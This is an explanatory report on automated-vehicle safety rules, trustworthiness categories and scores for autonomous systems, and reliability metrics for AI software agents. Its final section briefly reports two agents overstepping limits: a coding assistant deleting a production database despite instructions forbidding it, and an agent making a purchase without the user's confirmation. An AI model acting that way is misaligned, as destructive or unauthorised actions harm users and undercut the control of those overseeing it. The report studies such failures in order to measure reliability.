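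The lack of a number probably has several practical causes. The UN Regulation covers vehicles from light four-wheelers to coaches and heavy trucks, and the French figures suggest that a single rate would fit them badly. Demonstrating any useful rate would also take years of driving on public roads. No one knows how often competent and careful drivers crash, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

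Governments were still working out what the standard means shortly before the vote. In its *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), dated 31 May, the UK proposed asking each manufacturer to explain how it had determined the level of a competent and careful driver. Some might model a reference driver's reactions, while others might list the behaviour such a driver would show. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same requirement using different definitions of a competent and careful driver.

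"Unreasonable risk" proved just as hard to explain. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed that a performance problem in service should count as an unreasonable risk only when its frequency and severity present an unreasonable risk. The wording is circular, although it makes clear that not every performance problem counts.

The UN Regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months. Countries in the separate agreement on technical regulations are expected to start turning the global technical regulation made under it into national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that they may incorporate all or part of that regulation, or give written notice that they can't.

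### Britain, China and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses nearly the same standard as the UN. The government must write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and at making roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without such vehicles. The Act sets no crash rate for either aim.

British courts already use the standard of the "careful and competent driver" in cases of careless and dangerous driving. They judge what a person did on one occasion, so they don't need to know how often such a driver crashes. An authority approving a fleet of thousands of cars does need to know that, but the standard doesn't specify a crash rate.

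The Act's second aim is closer to a statistical test, because it concerns safety on the roads as a whole. The two aims could conflict, since a fleet might drive more safely than the average person, and so reduce deaths, but still be less safe than a careful and competent driver.

China issued a mandatory national standard in August 2026. At the UNECE meeting in January, its representative had said that the corresponding national rules were based on the UN draft but included additional and more detailed provisions. The UN text may therefore serve as a common minimum, but a vehicle that meets it will not necessarily meet China's requirements.

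The United States has no federal performance standard specific to automated driving. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) notes that existing vehicle standards mainly assume a human driver. A standard for automated driving is difficult to write because American law requires it to be objective enough for manufacturers to check their own compliance. A European authority can approve a vehicle because it finds the argument for its safety convincing, but NHTSA, the American regulator, can't easily base a standard on that kind of judgment.

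NHTSA wrote in its January 2025 proposal for a voluntary national programme, *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*, that the data, methods and metrics for such standards "do not yet exist". The injury data have improved since then, but mostly for one company.

A rulemaking called "ADS Performance Assessment" (RIN 2127-AM99) is meant to identify metrics that predict and track safety outcomes. None of these governments has come closer to meeting the verification community's request for agreed metrics. Tracking outcomes is easier than predicting them, because it mainly requires companies to report crashes and miles in the same form. Prediction requires evidence that near misses and hard braking predict safety outcomes in automated fleets, and that evidence is still lacking.

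Politics also limits American rulemaking. In a 2026 notice, NHTSA lists its current policy principles, which include keeping existing operations safe, removing unnecessary regulatory barriers and enabling commercial deployment. A demanding safety threshold before launch would be hard to reconcile with the last two.

| Rules | How safe the vehicle must be | Overall number | Who decides before launch |
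|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2022 | No more dangerous than comparable manual driving | 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, as an example | A national approval authority |
| UN Regulation, 2026 | No unreasonable risk, and at least the level of a competent and careful driver | None | A national approval authority |
| Britain, 2024 | At least the level of careful and competent drivers, with better road safety overall | None | The government |
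| US federal rules | No standard specific to automated driving | None | The manufacturer |

California's rules add a state permit, but they leave "unreasonable risk" undefined too.

### Positive risk balance

The simplest numerical test is whether automated cars cause less harm overall than the driving they replace. Engineers call this a positive risk balance, a phrase that Germany's ethics commission on automated driving used in 2017. A paper published by BMW Group, with input from other carmakers and suppliers, sets out how to demonstrate such a balance against average human driving. The EU's definition of unreasonable risk is slightly weaker because it requires only that overall risk does not rise.

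The case for a numerical safety standard is that outsiders can understand and enforce it. A regulator that sets a maximum injury rate can withdraw a permit when a fleet exceeds it, without finding the flaw in a long technical argument. Companies know the target in advance, and the public can see whether two companies have met the same target. A numerical standard can also account for benefits that a search for faults can miss. If a fleet halves deaths, keeping it off the road because it sometimes makes strange mistakes will result in more deaths.

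Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, is a well-known critic of relying on this balance. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that existing definitions of safety assume a human supervisor and focus on reducing the risk from hazards engineers have already identified. Removing the driver greatly widens the range of safety concerns. The car itself must then respect legal and ethical limits, including some that an average rate of harm doesn't measure.

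One of Koopman's concerns is that a lower total can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. Suppose automated cars replaced all the human drivers in a city, with these results:

| Deaths a year | Human drivers | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 70 | 20 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 30 | 45 |
| Total | 100 | 65 |

Total deaths fall by 35%, so the risk balance is positive, but 50% more pedestrians and cyclists die than before. They don't choose to ride in the cars, and they get little of the benefit. The same problem arises if the extra deaths are concentrated in one neighbourhood, or among people whom the cameras recognise less reliably.

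Waymo's record doesn't show such a transfer, since its injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists fell about as much as its other injury crashes. The objection is therefore weaker against Waymo, but it still applies to the test, because a less careful company could make such a transfer and still pass.

Defenders of numerical limits can answer by setting a separate limit for each group. The EU regulation already does something like this. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), an addendum to the earlier guidance, reproduces a clause requiring manufacturers to show that risk does not increase overall or in any safety-relevant scenario. The cars in the example would fail this requirement in scenarios with pedestrians.

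This answer is hard to apply because it needs so much evidence. If pedestrians accounted for a fifth of the deaths that the EU limit allows, their share would be one death per 50 million hours, and a fleet would need 150 million hours without a pedestrian death to show that it met that limit. Dividing the limit further, by district or age group, would take longer still. Using injuries instead of deaths would help regulators a great deal, but there will always be too little data for very fine divisions.

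Koopman also objects that judging safety by averages excuses negligence. A person who runs a red light and kills someone can't escape responsibility by pointing to twenty years of careful driving, and he sees no reason to give a computer that defence. Waymo's school-bus violations illustrate the problem because they barely affected its crash rate.

Supporters of risk balance can reply that a regulator can use a crash rate to decide whether the service may continue, and use recalls or penalties to deal with particular faults. They might also argue that courts punish negligent drivers partly to deter them, and that a computer needs correction instead, but this argument is weaker because the company that trains, tests and releases the computer can be deterred.

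The UN drafters tried to address negligence directly in the January draft, which required that the system comply with traffic rules and that its driving "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, objected in its comments to NHTSA that no driving system can be guaranteed never to cause a collision, since sensors can be blocked and stopping takes distance. It also pointed out that traffic laws differ between states and often call for judgement.

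These are fair objections to using the clauses as American test requirements. They also illustrate Koopman's point, because the Alliance would replace the ban on causing collisions with a requirement for the absence of unreasonable risk, which would allow some of those collisions.

The Alliance's position on measurement is less consistent. It criticises the competent and careful driver standard because nobody can currently quantify it, and asks for objective metrics for particular scenarios. Until those exist, it wants NHTSA to rely on "absence of unreasonable risk", which nobody can quantify either. The looser phrase may suit manufacturers better because it doesn't require them to match a specified driver.

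### What a safety case adds

In a safety case, the manufacturer can explain things that a crash rate doesn't show, such as why pedestrians are no worse off, how the car behaves near school buses and what happens when a sensor fails. An authority can also read the safety case before launch, when there is no crash rate yet.

The *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025), from the American consumer group Center for Auto Safety, asks regulators to confirm that a company has a comprehensive safety case that qualified independent auditors have passed. It defines risk as a combination of likelihood and consequence, but adds that either may make a risk unacceptable. A very rare failure could therefore be disqualifying if its consequences were bad enough, regardless of its effect on the average risk.

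But how strictly a safety case is judged depends on the authority assessing it. Graydon and Holloway found no validated way to measure confidence in such arguments, so two competent authorities could reasonably disagree about the same one. This matters more under the UN Regulation because countries that apply it recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer could apply to the authority it expects to be most lenient. A common numerical threshold would make it harder for manufacturers to do this.

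In practice, the two approaches overlap. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) describes how Waymo includes several kinds of acceptance criteria in its safety case. The criteria vary with the potential severity of a crash, the car's role in the conflict, the driving skill involved and whether the system is working normally. They also apply at different levels of aggregation, from a single event to the fleet's total. This answers much of Koopman's criticism of averages. However, Waymo chooses the criteria, and another company could build an equally well-organised case around weaker ones.

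Koopman's arguments are good reasons not to approve a car merely because its expected crash rate is low, but they aren't reasons against also requiring a low rate. Regulators could demand a convincing safety case before launch and set a maximum injury rate, to be enforced once the fleet has driven far enough to show whether it meets the limit. This would give the public some protection if the safety case was persuasive but wrong.

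### Secrecy, liability and the shortage of auditors

The EU system already collects much of the data needed to calculate a shared injury rate. Manufacturers must notify authorities without delay of crashes that cause injuries needing medical help, an airbag deployment or damage above a threshold. They also report every year, and Ciuffo and colleagues expect them to be able to supply total distance and operating hours. American federal crash reports lack this exposure data. But European manufacturers send their reports to authorities and the Commission, so the public can't compare companies just because the data is collected.

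The evidence behind a safety case is even harder to see. Under the EU rules, the manufacturer keeps its confidential analysis and lets the authority inspect it, for example at the manufacturer's engineering offices. The Alliance wants strict limits on disclosure under any American version of the UN rules, arguing that a safety case represents years of investment and could reveal design choices to competitors, though it would accept redacted public versions. Redaction is reasonable for source code and supplier contracts, but crash counts, miles and acceptance criteria reveal much less about how a system works, and they are what outsiders most need to compare systems.

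Even a shared injury rate requires agreement on what to report. The Alliance complains that the UN draft's threshold of "medical attention" could include getting a bandage from a pharmacy, and that a car may need towing after a minor knock to its sensors. It prefers NHTSA's existing thresholds. If Europe and America keep different thresholds, the same fleet will have two injury rates.

Liability gives companies another reason to write down as little as possible. In an American lawsuit, the injured person's lawyers can demand internal documents, and a candid safety case lists everything the company thought might go wrong. The Alliance wants to prevent internal safety analyses from being used as admissions in court. Without that protection, engineers may leave their doubts out of the safety case, making it less useful to the regulator. But too much protection could deprive injured people of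 evidence that a company knew about a danger. The Alliance also notes that the draft doesn't settle who is responsible if an independent reviewer approves a case and the car later proves unsafe.

Authorities may also lack the staff to judge what they receive. Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues describe the European assessment as a series of spot checks, in which officials examine whether the argument is understandable and logical and whether the manufacturer has completed its validation plans. Officials can also run or request their own tests. As in a financial audit, sampling works well if the auditor knows where mistakes are likely to be, but few people know this about automated vehicles because they are still new.

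The Alliance claims that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth that the UN draft expects. It opposes review before launch, so it has an interest in making this claim. But it is right that the United States has no type-approval authority and would have to build or hire one. It also correctly points out that the draft left the auditors' qualifications unclear and set no frequency for audits.

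A numerical threshold would reduce how much argument officials have to read, but experts would still have to check the mileage, the crash classifications and the human benchmark. The San Francisco benchmarks show that competent researchers can differ fivefold on the human benchmark.

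## Trustworthiness categories, transparency levels and combined scores

Trustworthiness includes safety and other qualities such as privacy, security and openness to inspection. Researchers agree on a few of these qualities but have no accepted list with a metric for each. Transparency has had a published scale since 2022, although there is little sign that manufacturers use it. Researchers have also proposed combining the qualities into a single score, but the score depends on the chosen weights, and a good score can hide a dangerous weakness.

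### Two reviews of what trustworthiness contains

Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues (2026) found no common view of trustworthiness in the 128 works they examined for *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems*. Their lists range from 5 characteristics to more than 40. Most authors want a system to be dependable, which includes being reliable and safe, and they usually add security and transparency. Beyond that core, Máté and colleagues know of no widely accepted classification for autonomous systems that comes with metrics. Models specific to autonomous systems tend to be abstract. One divides trustworthiness into competence and ethical integrity, then into skills, motives, honesty and character, which engineers would struggle to measure.

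The review attributes the disagreement to four causes:

| Cause | How authors differ |
|---|---|
| What counts as an autonomous system | Some include simple automated controllers, while others mean robots or software that learns |
| Which feature of autonomy matters most | It may be the responsibility people hand over, the lack of monitoring, the system's opacity or the way it changes as it learns |
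| Whose view they take | Some study how users form trust, engineers want measurable parameters, and regulators want compliance with the law |
| The application | A medical device needs checks that a less critical product doesn't, and a system with AI components raises questions of bias that a rule-based one may not |

A committee could settle what counts as an autonomous system, but stakeholders and applications would still differ. For example, a passenger and an accident investigator need different things.

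Chance and colleagues had earlier collected the terms used in more than 60 papers and standards, counted them and sorted them by meaning into eight categories. They order the categories roughly from the most objective to the most subjective:

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Carrying out tasks without fault and within permitted resources |
| Reliability | Performing consistently under stated conditions for a stated time |
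| Robustness | Coping with adverse conditions, and being easy to repair or adapt |
| Security | Resisting attack, misuse and unauthorised access |
| Compatibility | Exchanging information and sharing surroundings with people and other systems |
| Usability | Being available, responsive and satisfying to use |
| Regulatability | Being easy to verify, explain and understand |
| Ethical | Doing good, avoiding harm, acting fairly and preserving human decision-making |

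The eight categories do not include safety. Avoiding harm comes under the ethical category, which is the most subjective. Máté and colleagues instead make safety a separate characteristic and give integrity levels as a metric for it. The categories also overlap. For example, the description of security includes maintaining the system's reliability.

Both reviews treat reliability, security and the ability to check a system as parts of trustworthiness. They also agree that the relevant qualities depend on the application and the stakeholders, and that many qualities lack good metrics. Máté and colleagues included the earlier review among their 128 works, so this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent reviews would be.

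Counting how often authors use a term doesn't measure how much that quality matters, and sorting the terms takes judgement. Chance and colleagues grouped "reputable" with "reliable", although a reputation depends on what people think of a system. Máté and colleagues object that the earlier review mixes in literature on human-robot interaction and other fields, which blurs the concerns specific to autonomy. Their own study was a rapid review, a method that gives up some rigour for speed. They found 112 of the works by manual searching and following citations, and added 16 after a language model helped them screen 343 more records.

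Practitioners face the same shortage of metrics. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) lists properties with a definition and a metric for each, but the metric for autonomy, observability and certification is "None". Some of the other metrics are incomplete. For example, it defines availability as the mean time to failure divided by the sum of that time and the mean time to recovery. A robot that runs for 9 hours before failing and takes 1 hour to recover is therefore 90% available, and so is one that runs for 900 hours and takes 100 to recover, though a hospital would find them very different to work with.

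### Whose expectations count

ISO/IEC TS 5723, a vocabulary published in 2022, defines trustworthiness as "the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Máté and colleagues propose a model with the same two elements. "Ability" is whether the system dependably does what it is meant to do, and "assessability" is whether stakeholders can check this and justify their confidence.

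| Part | Characteristics | Examples of metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Meeting requirements, reliability, safety, security, resilience | Test coverage, failure rate, integrity level, success rate of attacks, recovery time |
| Assessability | Transparency, explainability, interpretability, accountability | Transparency level, users' comprehension scores, completeness of logs |

The characteristics come mainly from a risk management framework by NIST, the US standards institute. Máté and colleagues map 20 earlier works onto the two parts, and 17 of these cover both. They describe the mapping as their own interpretation, not as proof that the field has converged. They also say that metrics for assessability are less standardised than those for ability, and that the model still needs empirical validation.

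Because the ISO definition refers to expectations, the same machine can be trustworthy to one group and not to another. Máté and colleagues illustrate this with a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera. Its users want it to clean the floors, return to its dock and not leak footage from their homes. A certification agency wants evidence of electrical safety, a security analysis and a record of who has accessed the data. The researchers therefore write a separate list for users, which adds privacy and drops safety, security and accountability because users largely don't consider them.

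Dropping safety seems to be a mistake because it confuses trust with trustworthiness. People expect not to have a battery fire even if they have never thought about one. Máté and colleagues make a similar mistake when they suggest checking that the finished scores correlate with stakeholders' perceived trust, because a dangerous robot should get a low trustworthiness score even if people trust it.

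This is partly because the ISO wording does not require the expectations to be reasonable. A manufacturer could satisfy it by teaching customers to expect very little. It also does not specify who counts as a stakeholder, and a visitor filmed by the vacuum cleaner may have stricter expectations than its owner.

Máté and colleagues treat privacy and fairness as requirements that a particular application may add, rather than as permanent parts of the model. Engineers then assess whether the system meets them. This keeps the model general, but it gives whoever writes the requirements a lot of influence. For example, two vacuum cleaners could both meet all their requirements even if only one manufacturer had included privacy.

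### Transparency levels in IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001 shows how a vague quality such as transparency can be tested. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), who describe the draft standard in *IEEE P7001*, noticed that people can check whether a robot has particular features that help others understand it. Transparency had at first seemed impossible to measure because it is not a physical property like energy consumption. IEEE published the final version in March 2022, and the AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022) lists it as free to access.

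The draft defines transparency as the transfer of honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form that is meaningful to the person receiving it. Since people need different information, it has separate scales for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0, for no transparency, to 5. An assessor decides for each level whether the required feature is present. These are the levels for two of the groups, in a shortened version for robots:

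| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual explains how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device records the surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual takes the form of an interactive visual guide or simulation | A log records sensor readings, commands and movements, with times |
| 3 | The robot can explain what it has just done | The log follows an existing standard and includes the robot's main decisions |
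| 4 | The robot can answer "what would you do if...?" | The log also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Designers supply tools for visualising the log |

Data recorders in driverless cars showed investigators what went wrong but not why, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. The higher transparency levels for investigators address this problem.

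Winfield and colleagues rate an imaginary teddy bear called RoboTED, which connects to the internet, recognises faces, holds conversations and moves on motorised limbs.

| Group | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual warns parents about risks such as addiction and over-trust, and there is an online visual guide |
| General public | 1 | The bear announces that it is a robot when it wakes up |
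| Safety certifiers | 2 | It has a toy safety certificate, and certifiers can read how its makers validated it |
| Accident investigators | 2 | It keeps a data log |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | They can obtain its ethical risk assessment |

Two assessors should usually agree on whether a toy has a data log, so the ratings are probably more repeatable than a general impression of transparency. They also take little effort to produce, and designers can use them to see what they could add. In this example, the bear has a log only because an earlier risk assessment recommended one.

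The presence of a feature doesn't show how well it works. A manual may satisfy an assessor and still confuse most parents. Explanations can also mislead people. Winfield and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which tools for explaining a model made data scientists overconfident in it. A higher transparency level could therefore lead people to trust a system more than it deserves.

The rule for compliance is also weak. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group, and almost every robot does so by coming with a manual. Winfield and colleagues say that calling a system "compliant" without giving its levels would be misleading. Averaging the levels would also mislead, because the numbers only rank features within one scale. The users' scale is not cumulative either, so a robot at level 3 might explain its last action but have no manual.

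A higher transparency level is not always better. An explanation of RoboTED's behaviour could reveal personal information about the child who owns it. In a second imaginary example, the makers of a hospital vacuum cleaner decide in advance that accident investigators need level 3 but not level 4, because the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn. The standard leaves such decisions to an ethical risk assessment, so it provides scales but no acceptance criterion.

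Researchers have used IEEE 7001 to some extent. The paper by Winfield and colleagues has 95 citations, and Máté and colleagues use the standard's stakeholder groups and levels in their own model. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) defines transparency in line with the standard, and the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* includes the standard. But none of these rates a product on sale, and both worked examples are fictional.

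Even specialists sometimes overlook the standard. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) offers a scale for how transparent people perceive a robot to be, and says the field previously lacked a standardised measure of robot transparency. The European Defence Agency's entry on transparency relies on a list of factors from a software company's blog.

One likely reason for the slow uptake is that nobody has to use the standard. Winfield and Studley (2023) explain in *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* that standards are voluntary unless regulations require them or a contract makes them commercially necessary. They also point out that a care robot in a British care home arguably falls under the workplace safety regulator, but no regulator oversees the same robot in a private home.

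### Star ratings and weighted totals

Five separate transparency ratings are a lot for a shopper to take in, and they cover only one quality. Chance and colleagues respond to the call for a trust index that anyone could understand by sketching a star rating with three tiers. The lowest tier requires one assessment method and minimum compliance with the relevant standards, and it suits only low-risk uses. The highest tier requires at least two different methods, such as mathematical proof and physical testing, as well as full compliance and extensive work to match users' trust to what the system can do. It suits uses at any level of risk.

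The stars mostly reflect how varied the evidence is, so, like the rigour levels for aviation software, they don't show how often a system fails. The lowest tier may also be adequate for a small vacuum cleaner, but most shoppers would take it to mean a poor product.

The French government's Confiance.ai programme has worked on a method that combines the qualities themselves. Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues (2023) set it out in *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*. They accept that nobody can "measure" trustworthiness in the strict sense, because it is not a physical property that one can compare with a reference quantity. But each attribute can still have a place on some scale, and a decision-making technique called multi-criteria analysis can combine the scales in four steps:

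1. Assessors arrange the attributes in a tree, with overall trustworthiness at the root and specific attributes such as accuracy at the tips.
2. They choose a metric or an assessment method for each specific attribute.
3. They convert every result to a scale from 0, where the quality is absent, to 1, where the system fully satisfies the criterion.
4. They combine the converted scores into a total that reflects what stakeholders consider important.

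Assigning attributes to categories requires subjective choices well before the final step. For example, explainability could belong under either ethics or interaction with people, and Mattioli and colleagues admit that they chose its category arbitrarily.

Converting the results to a common scale has a larger effect. Suppose one robot runs for 400 hours between failures and another for 200. If the full score of 1 requires 500 hours, the robots score 0.8 and 0.4. If it requires 2,000 hours, they score 0.2 and 0.1, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1. Reliability then has a quarter of its former influence on the total, even though its official weight is unchanged. Mattioli and colleagues recommend using an established procedure to derive these scales from stakeholders' preferences, which at least makes the choice deliberate.

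The most common way to combine the scores is a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. The following scores for two home-care robots are invented:

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Transparency | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Privacy | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Safety | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| **Total with equal weights** | **0.775** | **0.738** |
| **Total with 40% on safety and 20% on each of the others** | **0.70** | **0.75** |

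Robot A scores higher with equal weights, and Robot B scores higher when safety counts for 40%. If the other three qualities share the remaining weight equally, the order changes when safety's weight passes about 31%. Reasonable people could choose weights on either side of that figure, so they could accept every measurement and still disagree about which robot is more trustworthy. A manufacturer that could influence the weights would also have an easy way to improve its robot's rank.

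The equal-weight total hides how unsafe Robot A is. Its safety score is half its rival's, yet it comes first because it scores well on everything else. If its safety score fell to zero, its total would still be 0.675, which might look respectable on a label. Graydon and Holloway found the same fault in techniques for scoring safety arguments, where an average could conceal one neglected hazard.

A weighted sum also assumes that the criteria are independent. Transparency and explainability overlap, for example, so a system with good explanations may get credit twice. Mattioli and colleagues suggest a more flexible formula, the Choquet integral, which weights every combination of criteria as well as each criterion separately.

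With two criteria, the Choquet integral is the lower score plus the difference between the two scores multiplied by the weight of the higher-scoring criterion alone. Suppose assessors give reliability and safety a weight of 0.2 each on their own and a weight of 1 together. A robot that scores 0.9 for reliability and 0.3 for safety gets 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42, while a robot that scores 0.6 for both gets 0.6. An equally weighted average would give both robots 0.6.

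This flexibility makes the formula harder to agree on. A weighted sum of the nine characteristics that Máté and colleagues list would need nine weights. A full Choquet integral would need 510, one for each combination of characteristics except the empty set and the full set. Assessors can simplify this by considering only pairs of characteristics, but they would still have to justify many numbers that few stakeholders could interpret. In 2023, Mattioli and colleagues described the combining step as unfinished, so the method had not yet produced an overall score.

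### Minimum thresholds and profiles

If each important quality has a minimum threshold, a system can't pass on a high average while failing on one of them. If the home-care robots needed a safety score of at least 0.6, Robot A would fail whatever the weights. Chance and colleagues build this into their assessment process. Stakeholders first choose the qualities that matter for the application and rate the risk attached to each. Assessors then compare each quality with the relevant standard, and a system that falls short of any standard goes back to its developers.

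They illustrate this with an imaginary swarm of robots. The swarm's task performance is above the minimum, but it fails on idle time because its robots stand idle too much. The remedy is to use fewer robots. An average might have hidden the problem, because the good task performance could have offset the idle time.

With a pass/fail threshold, a robot that scores 0.59 can fail while one that scores 0.61 passes, although the difference may be smaller than the measurement error. The chance of wrongly failing a robot also rises with the number of thresholds. If a satisfactory robot has a 5% chance of wrongly failing each of nine independent tests, it has a 37% chance of failing at least one. Chance and colleagues also found that there was not yet a standard for setting thresholds for qualities such as fairness and cooperation.

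A profile avoids weights by reporting each quality separately, as the five transparency ratings do. Máté and colleagues propose something similar for the vacuum cleaner, with up to four levels for each characteristic. For example, covering more than 80% of the floor might earn level 1, and more than 98% level 4. If one product were at least as good as another on every quality and better on some, everyone could agree on the order without discussing weights. The home-care robots can't be ranked this way because Robot A leads on three qualities and Robot B on one, so buyers would have to decide what matters to them.

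Presentation can still distort a profile. Chance and colleagues and Mattioli and colleagues use radar charts, which plot each quality on a spoke and join the points into a shape. Readers tend to judge the size of the shape, but its area depends on the order of the spokes. With scores of 1, 1, 0.2 and 0.2, the area is 80% larger when the two high scores are next to each other than when they are opposite, so a plain table is probably safer. Mattioli and colleagues point out that radar charts also don't show how the attributes depend on one another.

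Thresholds and profiles work well together. A regulator could set minimums for safety and security, which protect people who never chose the product, and let buyers compare products on the other categories. This would require agreement on a few thresholds instead of a complete set of weights, but it would not produce the single number that makes an index attractive.

### A safety indicator for consumers

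A single number is easier to defend if it covers only one quality. The University of York's *System-level verification* presents a consumer safety indicator from a project at the Australian National University. The project compares the indicator to NCAP, the safety rating for new cars, but argues that robots need a different kind of test because their software may change within days, whereas a car's mechanical parts change over years. Developers can also prepare for fixed tests, such as one in which a dummy always crosses a car's path in the same way.

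The project's software instead searches for human movements that would cause a catastrophic accident, which the project calls "kamikaze" trajectories. It pairs safe movements with the nearest kamikaze ones, and the indicator is the average distance between them. A large distance means that people would have to behave very strangely to get hurt, rather than just take half a step in the wrong direction. Because the software looks for each robot's own weaknesses, a developer can't easily prepare for a known set of tests.

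Owners would have their robots tested again after every major software update. The project imagines a service like a car wash, where owners leave the robot for 15 to 30 minutes and come back for the result. Retesting would keep the evidence up to date, but only if owners take the trouble to bring the robot in or can upload a copy of its software.

The indicator is also an average, so it can hide a rare but serious weakness. Suppose nine of a robot's safe paths are 2 metres from the nearest dangerous one and the tenth is 10 centimetres away. Its average distance is 1.81 metres, so it scores higher than a robot whose ten safe paths are all 1.5 metres from the nearest dangerous one. Publishing the smallest distance beside the average would reveal this weakness.

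Comparisons would also require every tester to generate the movements in the same way, and the project wants standards authorities to decide how. The project describes the testing method as "still in its infancy". The indicator covers only catastrophic accidents, so even a mature version would not measure privacy or whether a robot does its job.

### Can a machine be trustworthy?

Some philosophers think trustworthiness is the wrong concept to apply to AI. Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group that wrote the European Union's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) examine this objection in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*.

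The philosopher Mark Ryan argues that people should call AI reliable rather than trustworthy. People can rely on a seat belt, but trusting a friend also involves counting on the friend's goodwill or sense of obligation. Current AI systems have no goodwill, motives or moral obligations, so on Ryan's view they can be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. Adopting his view would leave engineers with only reliability, the part of the problem they know best how to measure.

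One possible reply is to define trust without referring to motives. On one such account, a doctor trusts a diagnostic system when she relies on it without gathering further information about what it can do. Zanotti and colleagues find this unsatisfactory because it makes trustworthiness little more than reliability, and they think people want more from AI.

Zanotti and colleagues give the example of software that detects skin cancer. It may match or outperform doctors in tests, yet some such systems do significantly worse on dark skin. Their reasoning is also hard to follow, and it may be unclear who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis. The researchers want a word that covers these ethical matters as well as accuracy. They propose separate concepts of trust in people and trust in AI, with a common core. In both, someone who is vulnerable and uncertain needs reliability and some further assurance.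 That assurance comes from moral obligation when we trust a friend, and from features such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy when we trust AI.

This reply is mostly convincing, but skin tone is a weaker example than it seems. Engineers could treat it as a reliability issue by publishing an error rate for each skin tone, much as they might publish separate failure rates for dry pavement and snow. Opacity and responsibility are better examples, because a system could make very few errors for anyone and still leave a patient with no explanation and no one to hold responsible.

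For metrics, the dispute is largely about the name. The ISO definition requires a system to meet expectations verifiably and doesn't mention motives, so assessors can use it without deciding what a machine can intend. Similarly, Máté and colleagues leave benevolence and integrity out of their two-part model because a machine can't "intend" good or "be honest" as a person can.

The objection is still a useful warning that a high "trustworthiness" score on a care robot may lead a shopper to think the machine means well. Goodwill and obligation belong to the people who design, sell and maintain the robot, and their conduct can change after the assessment. Mattioli and colleagues accordingly count the people, the development process and the governance behind a product among the sources of its trustworthiness. A score based only on the robot's behaviour would omit these sources.

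## Reliability measures for AI software agents

An AI software agent is a program in which a language model chooses its own steps toward a goal and carries them out with tools such as a web browser, a database or a code editor. It might book a flight, refund a customer or fix a bug. Developers usually report an agent's accuracy, the share of test tasks it completes. Accuracy doesn't show whether the agent will succeed again on the same task, or how much damage it does when it fails. Researchers have therefore proposed separate reliability measures. These work reasonably well in tests, but nobody can yet convert them into a failure rate for everyday use.

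Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that the word "agent" has no standard definition. OpenAI uses it for systems that independently accomplish tasks for a user. Anthropic uses it only for systems in which a language model directs its own processes and tool use. A program that follows a fixed script could meet the first definition but not the second, so two reports on "agent reliability" may cover quite different programs.

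### What accuracy leaves out

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) begins with agents that failed in use although their developers had judged them capable. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

The researchers, who work at Princeton, run each task several times and calculate outcome consistency, which is the average over all tasks of

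(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. One that always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1.

| | Agent A: 80% on every task | Agent B: always solves the same 80% | Agent C: always fails |
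|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one success in five attempts at a random task | 99.97% | 80% | 0% |
| Chance of five successes in five attempts at a random task | 33% | 80% | 0% |

A company could give Agent B the tasks it always solves and give the rest to its staff. It can't do this with Agent A, which may fail on any task. The score is meaningless without the accuracy, because an agent that fails consistently, such as Agent C, also scores 1.

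The last two rows show how often an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts and how often it succeeds on all k. The first measure suits a programmer who can run an agent several times and keep the best result, while the second suits an airline whose customers each get one attempt. Agent A scores almost perfectly on the first and poorly on the second. All-of-k success is probably the most useful single figure for an unattended agent, because an agent must be both accurate and consistent to score well.

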